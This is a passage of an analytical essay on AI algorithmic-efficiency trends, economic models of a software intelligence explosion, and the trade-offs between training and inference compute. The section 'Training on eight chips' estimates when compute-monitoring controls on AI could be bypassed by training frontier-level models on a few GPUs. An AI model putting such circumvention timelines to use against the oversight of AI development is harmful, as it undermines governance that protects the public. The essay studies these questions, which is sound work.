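In February 2026, Ho's best guess was 10x a year, including the stages after pretraining, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. He had also recalculated the uncertainty in the 2024 estimate with newer data, which gave an interval of 1.5x to 64x a year. His comparison of two OpenAI models is easier to check than any of the fitted equations. gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a gain of 2x to 5x a year.

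*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) has the newest estimate of the yearly rate. In October 2026 it estimated 2.5x a year, with a range of about 1.5x to 7.5x. Epoch AI's list of its research, *AI software progress*, had no newer estimate in November. Tadepalli's figure doesn't mean that progress has slowed, because it combines four older estimates. He also wanted to know how fast AI becomes cheaper to run, so his main source was an estimate of about 3x a year from the prices of open models. The lowest of the four, about 1.1x, counts only the gains that the ablation experiments found to be independent of scale.

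Other researchers often use the original 3x estimate without these qualifications. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies it by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher spending, and concludes that effective compute grows about tenfold a year.

### Training on eight chips

How long these trends continue matters to anyone who hopes to control AI by monitoring large clusters. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites the range of 3x to 60x a year and warns that such controls would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

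Suppose a model takes 5e26 FLOP to train today, about the estimate for Grok 4, and somebody wants to match it with eight H100s in a year. At 35% utilisation, each chip does 3.5e14 FLOP/s, so the eight of them do about 8.7e22 FLOP in a year. The compute needed has to fall by a factor of about 5,700. The wait is ln(5,700) divided by the logarithm of the yearly reduction:

| Compute needed falls each year by | Years before the run can start |
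|---|---|
| 1.1x (the 2024 estimate with its growth rate cut ninefold) | 79 |
| 3x | 7.9 |
| 6x | 4.8 |
| 60x | 2.1 |

The run itself takes another year. Lower utilisation matters much less than the rate of progress. At 15% utilisation, the wait is nine months longer if efficiency improves 3x a year, and less than three months longer if it improves 60x a year.

The choice of starting model matters more. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency triples each year, starting from GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 shortens the wait by about a year and a half, although the only difference is which company's model we start from.

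An eight-chip run at this level may be physically possible. Its 8.7e22 FLOP is slightly more than the 6e22 that a human brain does in 20 years, if the brain does 1e14 FLOP/s. But none of these trends can continue indefinitely. At 60x a year, the requirement would fall from 5e26 FLOP to a single operation in 15 years. Scher's data covers only about two and a half years, and the fall of about 150x at GPT-4's level is much smaller than the 5,700x that an eight-chip run would need.

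Small computers may also benefit less than the average suggests. In the ablation experiments, the largest gains grew with scale, and Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results were not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, so a developer who kept the same eight chips would eventually stop improving, however good the algorithms became. The researchers add that people with a fixed supply of chips might put more effort into methods for small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. We can't judge from the historical trend how well that would work, because the leading developers have had more compute almost every year.

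The fastest estimates also assume that somebody else keeps training large models. If the eight-chip developer needs to train on a stronger model's outputs, that model's owner can refuse access. Scher mentions a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude. Training data that others have already generated would still be available, but it would become less useful for catching up as frontier models improved.

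## Economic models of whether automated AI research would run short of compute

The rates of progress measured so far come from years when people did the research and their employers kept buying more chips. If AI systems took over the research, the workforce could grow much faster than any company can hire. Each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who might then find the next gain sooner. If this loop keeps speeding up AI progress on a fixed stock of chips, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion. The main objection is that testing ideas also takes chips, so a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

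### Why the loop can speed up or fizzle out

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the loop with a toy example that ignores testing. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers AI efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose ideas get harder to find, so that the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. But if each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Mathematically, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months, though physical limits would stop its growth first.

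Progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before. The usual measure is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI's central estimate of r is 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. Even with r below 1, progress could be fast for a while. If the first doubling took a month and r were 0.7, efficiency would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year.

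Epoch AI measured research effort in image recognition by the number of researchers, but their compute was growing at the same time. Some of the progress probably came from the additional compute, so we need a model that counts researchers and compute separately.

### The equations

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the rate at which algorithms improve as

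rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale.
- φ (phi) is the effect of past progress on new progress. If it is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last.
- K is experiment compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI.
- F combines K and L into a single amount of research effort.
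- λ (lambda) is at most 1 and allows for researchers who get in each other's way when they work in parallel.

For F they use a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity function:

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on compute, and ρ (rho) determines how well labour and compute can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker.

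Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, so F is also 1, and K then stays fixed while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the labour term disappears, so F approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.4, that limit is 2^2.5, or about 5.7. If λ is 1, an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress at most 5.7 times as fast as before. For ρ = −0.2, the limit is 2^5, or 32. At ρ = 0, F becomes the square root of K × L, which has no ceiling.

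The elasticity makes little difference until labour has grown a lot:

| Elasticity (ρ) | 10x the labour | 1,000x | 1,000,000x | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 2.4x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 2.8x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| 0.91 (−0.1) | 3.0x | 18x | 109x | 1,024x |
| 1 (0) | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | no limit |

Once AI does the research, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more copies. Whitfill and Wu work out when this leads to explosive growth:

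- if σ is below 1, φ has to be above 1
- if σ is exactly 1, φ + (1 − γ) × λ has to be above 1
- if σ is above 1, φ + λ has to be above 1

With φ = 0.75, λ = 0.6 and equal weights, which are close to Forethought's central guesses, the three sums are 0.75, 1.05 and 1.35. The first case therefore produces no explosion, the second a slow one and the third a faster one. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

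### Manufacturing as a guide to AI research

Epoch AI researchers argued that labour and compute probably complement each other, as labour and machines do elsewhere in the economy. They cited a 2014 study in which Oberfield and Raval estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. The Epoch AI researchers said this was low enough for a software-only explosion to stall before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

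In a reply for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson isn't sure where the "less than tenfold" figure comes from, and reconstructs the argument as a ceiling of about 6x on research speed. A ceiling on speed is a weaker obstacle than a ceiling on total progress, since research at six times the normal pace could still achieve a great deal before ideas became too hard to find. Davidson has been told that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, that range would put the ceiling between roughly 2x and 100x.

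He gives several reasons to expect a higher elasticity in AI research. The data come from factories that add workers, so they don't show what happens when the same workers become much smarter or think much faster. Smarter researchers can choose better experiments and stop hopeless ones early. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times as fast if all their colleagues became as good as the best one.

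Another reason is that estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that a business with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but eventually finds production methods that suit its new mix of inputs. This might take a factory decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work within days or weeks. In principle, they could even replace chips entirely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though nobody would do that in practice.

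Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible because he can't believe that trillions of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold. That is an intuition about the question in dispute, so it shouldn't persuade anyone who thinks experiments are the main constraint. His stronger argument is that the manufacturing estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

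Another reply is that experiments can come to need less compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. In the equation, A then multiplies K as well as L. Doubling both inputs doubles F at any elasticity, so the condition for an explosion becomes φ + λ > 1 even if labour and compute are poor substitutes. With the numbers above, the sum is 1.35 instead of 0.75.

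This doesn't work if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. A more efficient method reduces the compute an experiment needs, but the next model has more effective compute and needs a more demanding experiment, so the two effects cancel out. Davidson answers that labs can run fewer experiments near the size of their largest models than they could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. How often researchers need experiments of that size is still disputed.

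The reply Davidson ranks highest is that some ways of improving AI may need few large experiments. Researchers might make substantial progress by extrapolating from small tests or by building better tools around existing models. Only one such route has to work for progress to continue, whereas the low-elasticity formula assumes that progress stalls when either input runs short.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Whether ρ is −0.2 or 0 makes little difference when labour is 10 times greater than today, but at 1,000 times the speed-up is 10x if ρ is −0.2 and 32x if it is 0. Davidson says the difference is small throughout this range.

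### Compute has grown much faster than labour

A commenter on Davidson's argument pointed out that a low elasticity is hard to reconcile with history. Since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while human labour had grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it gets cheaper, but that share has grown.

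If compute grows 10,000 times as much as labour, then at an elasticity of 0.71 the value of a further 1% of compute, compared with a further 1% of labour, should fall by a factor of 10,000^0.4, or about 40. After such a fall, it would be quite a coincidence for both to be valuable today, yet companies are competing fiercely for chips and for researchers.

Davidson accepted this as evidence for a ρ above −0.2 in the simple model, but thought it was weaker evidence if the real input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. That number may have stayed level or even fallen since 2012, so it hasn't outgrown labour. The commenter made another argument that also covers this case. If a company had OpenAI's chips, but its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, it would surely make much slower progress. If less labour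 would slow research that much, it would be odd for more labour to stop helping at exactly the level today's companies have reached. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the version with large experiments. A defender of that version could still say that today's companies are near the point where chips become the limit.

### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies instead of factories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the companies changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. They got two answers that contradict each other:

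| What labour is combined with | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 |

A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two answers differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. The price of an operation fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies used so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, as it would if compute could easily replace people. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. The companies were then spending a growing share of their money on something that was getting more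 expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

We can't tell from the data which description is correct. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet it changed completely. This favours large experiments as the right input, but the estimate for large experiments depends on the weakest data in the study. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for the split between research and training compute, a press report that OpenAI's ratio was 1 to 3 in 2024, and they applied it to all four companies in every year. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments each company could run was constant. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

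Even the figure for 2024 is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs that year. If so, the rest of R&D used about nine times as much compute as final runs, not a third as much.

The estimate for raw compute also varies with the data and method used. Using only data from 2020 onwards reduces it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, which Whitfill and Wu describe as qualitatively similar. But a value below 1 means the inputs are complements rather than substitutes, which implies a ceiling. With equal weights, the ceiling would be around 300x, high enough to matter only late in an intelligence explosion.

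### How fast an explosion might be

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what happens after AI fully automates AI research. It assumes that a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, while its compute stays fixed. Each run of the simulation draws its main numbers at random from wide ranges:

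| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x | 8x | 32x |
| Returns to research when automation begins | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of normal progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years' worth will. A year of progress here means the amount that software improvements and extra compute have together produced per year recently. Forethought assumes that each has contributed half, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as usual to fit three years of progress into one.

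Most of the speed in the median case comes from the initial jump. If software improves eight times as fast for a year, it makes four years of normal progress, even without further acceleration. With returns of 1.2 and Forethought's median allowance for parallel work, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 3% less time than the one before. The returns also fall as the software approaches its limits, so progress eventually slows.

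Forethought reaches its median of 1.2 through five adjustments. It starts from Epoch AI's 1.4 for image recognition, doubles it because better training also makes AI more capable, and raises it to 4 for improvements after the main stage of training. It then lowers it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because software may come to resemble other fields, where ideas run out faster. The adjustments are reasonable, but several are little more than guesses, and the result is close to the threshold of 1.

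The result also depends on giving labour half the weight in research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour's weight is a third instead and the other central values stay the same, the returns fall from 1.2 to 0.8, so progress slows down after the initial jump.

The simulation doesn't test the compute objection, because it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1. Forethought's simple formula allows for some duplicated effort among the extra researchers and gives an initial speed-up of about 15x. With the same labour and an elasticity of 0.71, the speed-up would be 4.3x. That is a large gain, but already three quarters of the 5.7x ceiling. At that elasticity, automating research would cause a sudden jump in speed and very little acceleration afterwards. Forethought puts little faith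 in the specific numbers.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, avoids having to choose an elasticity. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists ask instead how much AI research speeds up when AI becomes slightly more capable. Their test for a self-sustaining acceleration is whether the product of three numbers is above 1:

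1. Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research inputs. They assume that both triple each year, so this is 1.
2. The fractional gain in research productivity from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. Epoch AI's data suggest 6.5.

One extra point therefore has to make research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive. The economists use reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

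A 9% gain per point, compounded over 15 points, makes research 3.6 times as productive. A 15% gain per point would make it about eight times as productive.

The conclusion depends heavily on the first number, the rate at which efficiency improves. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year once the later stages of training are included. If only that figure changes, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and the estimated 9% is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But if compute were fixed, the right figure might be the slower progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale. The paper gives this as 1.5x a year, which raises the threshold to about 42%. The economists also have no data on how much compute the companies use to run AI researchers, so even the growth in research inputs is partly a guess.

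The elasticity also matters for whether the 9% will last. If AI labour grows and experiment compute doesn't, each new point of capability may help less than the last. The paper also describes "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of a system and then runs out of things to fix. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process ends up needing no compute, total efficiency only doubles. Likewise, code that already runs at half the maximum speed a chip allows can only double in speed.

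Cunningham and Parker Whitfill discussed these bottlenecks in a July 2026 note for METR. They didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They called the calibration "very loose".

Reports of how much AI helps are hard to compare. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from using chatbots for short snippets to having agents write entire files.

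These changes are large, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. An engineer who produces eight times as much code may still wait as long for an experiment to finish, and some of the code may not be worth much. People's reports of their own productivity can also be wrong. These figures don't show how fast algorithms would improve if the company stopped adding chips.

AI companies' own reports show that models working alone generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complicated debugging. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples, after several researchers observed that AI was only getting the low-hanging fruit. In METR's test on the nanoGPT speedrun, six models started from a program that people had already optimised heavily. The Decoder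 reports that agents had made only small contributions by then. If agents mostly find the easy improvements, rapid early progress could lead people to overestimate how much agents will find later.

### The experiment that would measure the elasticity

The most direct way to measure the elasticity is to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and see how much they improve an algorithm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes this but notes that it would be expensive. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less. The cheapest alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

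Doubling a team's labour would be a poor test of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. With equal weights on the two inputs, research would be 1.38 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.71, 1.41 times at 1 and 1.47 times at 2.58, and no realistic experiment could reliably distinguish these results. A hundredfold increase in labour would make research 3.9, 10 or 35 times as fast. A company could create the same contrast by keeping a team's labour fixed and giving it a hundredth of its usual compute, which would slow it to 4%, 10% or 35% of its normal speed. Some teams would also need extra compute with unchanged labour, because a small slowdown could just mean that compute has a low weight.

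AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* roughly guessed that they would be 40% slower with a tenth of the compute. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, they would be 68% slower. Either compute matters less than the equal weights assume, or it is easier to replace than the elasticity assumes, or the researchers underestimated how much they rely on it.

The experiment would also have to check the winning ideas in a much larger training run. Otherwise, a team with little compute might appear to do well by finding tricks that work only in small models. Only the AI companies could easily afford such a check, and they would have to give up some of their own research compute to run it.

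## How developers trade model size, training and thinking time

A company has to decide how large to make its next model, how long to train it and how long to let it think about each question. A larger model usually predicts text better, but each token it writes costs more. Extra compute in training can make all later answers cheaper, and a model that thinks for longer can sometimes match one that took more compute to train.

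### Training a smaller model for longer

The Chinchilla law gives the best model size for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterward. A developer who expects many users can save compute overall by overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more tokens than is optimal under the law.

To see how much this saves, we need the formula behind the law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 training results from a graph in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

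loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the penalty for too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for too little data. The original researchers' fitting program had stopped too early. Their coefficients implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although they had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The corrected formula agrees with the ratio of 20 they used.

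Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its parameter penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752. A model half the size has a parameter penalty of 0.1037. To reach the same loss, it needs a data penalty of 0.0530, which takes 2.6 times as many tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOP | Tokens served before it beats the 70-billion model on total compute |
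|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9e23 | – |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 104 | 7.7e23 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 3.1e24 | 24 trillion |
| under 10.7 billion | no amount is enough | – | – | – |

The half-size model takes 30% more compute to train than Chinchilla, or about 1.8e23 extra FLOP. Writing a token takes 2 operations per parameter, so the smaller model saves 7e10 operations per token and makes up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Under the uncorrected formula, the half-size model would have taken 8% less compute to train than Chinchilla, so there would have been no trade-off.

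OpenAI (2026) announced in March 2026 that its APIs, the services through which other companies' software uses its models, were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute. At that rate, 2.5 trillion tokens take less than three hours. The traffic is spread across many models and presumably includes text they read as well as text they write, but a model that handled just 1% of it would still recover the extra training compute in 12 days. A company that serves a billion tokens a day would need seven years, so it should train the larger model.

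The formula is uncertain because the standard error on the 2085.43 is 1,293 and the original runs used at most 500 billion tokens, far fewer than the 3.65 trillion in the example. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Quality kept improving as they added tokens, but formulas fitted at ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated the benefit. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) also found that researchers need results from overtrained models to fit such a formula properly. The alternative formula in *Skaling* (2026) usually predicts results for models outside the fitted range better than Chinchilla's does.

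Halving the model may therefore require over 30% more training compute. But even if it doubled the training compute, serving OpenAI's API traffic with the smaller model would save enough compute to make up the difference in under ten hours. Data is a bigger obstacle to shrinking the model further, because a model of only 17.5 billion parameters would need 29 trillion tokens of good text, which few developers have.

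### Using fewer parameters and rougher numbers

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the computation per token without shrinking the model. Many of the model's layers contain separate blocks, called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion for any one token, so writing a token takes about 1e10 operations, instead of about 2.3e11 if it used them all. The computer still has to hold all 117 billion parameters in memory, because the next token may need different experts.

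This design also changes the best amount of training data. A comment on *How to update if pre-training is dead* suggests that a model that uses one in 32 of its parameters might need about 240 training tokens per active parameter. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-0528 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 400 for each active parameter. It looks extremely overtrained by Chinchilla's standard but only mildly overtrained by the comment's estimate.

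*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that models have been shrinking by about 42% a year relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size, which suggests growing overtraining. But the paper counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models, so part of the trend may come from the spread of that design.

Lower precision lets a model run on fewer chips and often run faster. At 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b would take up 234 GB, which needs three H100s with 80 GB each. At 4 bits it takes up about 59 GB and fits on one. The chip also fetches only a quarter as much data for each token, and fetching data is often what slows it down. The number of operations stays the same, though an H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. Rounding the parameters introduces errors, and rounding too coarsely makes the model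 noticeably worse.

### Practising and thinking for longer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Generating each token of an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes about 6. Reinforcement learning therefore takes about a third more compute per token than ordinary training, even if the model learns from every attempt.

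Models trained to solve mathematics and coding problems learned to write long chains of reasoning in which they try an approach, detect mistakes and start again. Users can get a better answer by letting the model write more. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 7e13 operations for a 500-token answer. If it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 2.9e15 operations, or 41 times as many.

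The gains shrink as the reasoning gets longer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 43, 52, 55, 55 and 57 for the same model at five effort settings, from low to maximum, so nine of the 14 points gained come from the first step.

Another option is to have a small model answer many times and keep a correct attempt. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) works out the best combination of model size, training tokens and number of attempts. It fixes one compute budget for training and another for answering, which uses 2 × parameters × attempts per token. Within those budgets, a smaller model can train on more tokens and make more attempts. In one test, a model with 37 million parameters trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, compared with 889 for Google's Gemma 2 9B. The small model could make 27 attempts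 with the compute that a 455-million-parameter model needed for two. When predicting the last word of a passage, the small model got at least one attempt right on 50% of the questions, compared with 27% for the larger one.

Small, heavily overtrained models did best on all eight tasks. They also did best after further training on the three tasks where Roberts and colleagues tried it, although the ideal amount of overtraining was then somewhat lower. But all the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and some scores were close to zero. The scoring also counts a question as solved if any attempt is right. That suits code that automatic tests can check, but for most work someone still has to find the one good answer among 27 attempts.

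### The exchange rate between training and inference

How much extra inference compute makes up for less training therefore depends a lot on the task. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated the rate from evidence on five techniques:

| Type of task | Extra compute per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts or very narrow skills | 10x to 100x | about 10x |
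| Tasks that take several steps of reasoning or split into easier parts | 100x to 1,000x | about 100x |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 10,000x |

They had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics. Conversely, they expected that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training could cut the compute needed for each answer about tenfold.

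Each technique works only over a limited range. In the board game Hex, the trade-off between training and searching through possible moves disappeared as programs approached perfect play. Overtraining a smaller model to match Chinchilla can reduce inference compute by at most a factor of 6.5, because under the corrected formula no model smaller than 10.7 billion parameters can reach Chinchilla's loss. Villalobos and Atkinson had thought a factor of 10 was possible, with 100 times the training compute. Combining techniques helps, but usually saves less than their separate savings suggest.

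Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a similar rate for current models, but it relies partly on the same study. Ruiloba Portilla's newer data provides a better check. He concludes that cutting training compute tenfold requires about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude) more inference. His main example is a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models in one band of training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach that score, about 14 times (1.2 orders of magnitude) as many as the 111,300 needed by models with ten times the training compute.

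Ruiloba Portilla counts tokens, which may overstate the extra compute the weaker model needs to generate its answers, because a model trained with less compute is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, as Chinchilla recommends, the weaker model has about a third as many parameters. Generating 14 times as many tokens then takes about 4.5 times the compute. He also compares the best models from different developers and dates, so some of the difference may come from better methods.

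The clearest comparison in his data is between gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every length of reasoning. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. Longer thinking seems least able to make up for less training on the hardest problems.

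If developers can trade training for inference reasonably well, a company shouldn't spend vastly more on one than on the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives the example of a company that spends 1 unit on training and 100 on inference. If ten times the training allows a tenth of the inference, the company can spend 10 on each and cut the total from 101 to 20. When the exchange is uneven, total spending is lowest at the split where a small shift saves as much on one as it adds to the other. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, 1% less training takes 1.4% more inference, so the company should spend 58% on training and 42% on inference.

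In 2024 OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final training runs. The two amounts are of the same order of magnitude, as Epoch AI predicts, but far from a 58 to 42 split. OpenAI may have run out of good ways to make answers cheaper, or it may have underestimated demand when it chose the size of its models. If experiments are counted as training, OpenAI spent more on training than on inference.

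The best split also depends on the hardware. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Chips are improving faster at running models than at raw arithmetic, which makes long reasoning relatively cheaper.

### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to new reasoning methods. Before about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for the later stages. The new methods made reinforcement learning productive enough that a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would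 have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later stages could get the same result by spending $20 million and $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough and depends on the test.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But a larger model takes longer to attempt each practice task, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good tasks. It was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were better at coding and people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since 2023. Continuing the old trend would have taken a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such a run would have used about half of OpenAI's chips for three months.

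Some people took GPT-4.5 as evidence that very large models are no longer worth building. Glenn Lockwood, an engineer who had worked on Microsoft's training clusters, notes in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o, and estimates that each copy needed about 120 GPUs. He says the chips used to train such models are so new that they fail in ways nobody has seen before, and specialists have to watch them around the clock for months. In a couple of dozen recent training runs, developers instead trained moderately sized models for hours or days. These were just the runs he happened to have data on, so they may not be typical of the leading companies.

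A comparison with Meta's Llama 3 models suggests that making models larger still improved them. Meta released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, so it probably trained them in similar ways. tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used them to predict how much better than GPT-4 a model with ten times the pretraining compute should be, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least that well. This evidence suggests that GPT-4.5 was poor value because reinforcement learning could improve models for less money.

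Epoch AI expected that advantage to be temporary. It cited an estimate that compute for the later stages of training could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and after that each further tripling would cost about as much as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

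The prediction seems to have been right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making it behave as intended). Infobae's figures also imply a larger training run than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, although the plausible ranges for the two models overlap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 1e26 FLOP, so a return to much larger training runs isn't universal.

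### Learning from a larger model

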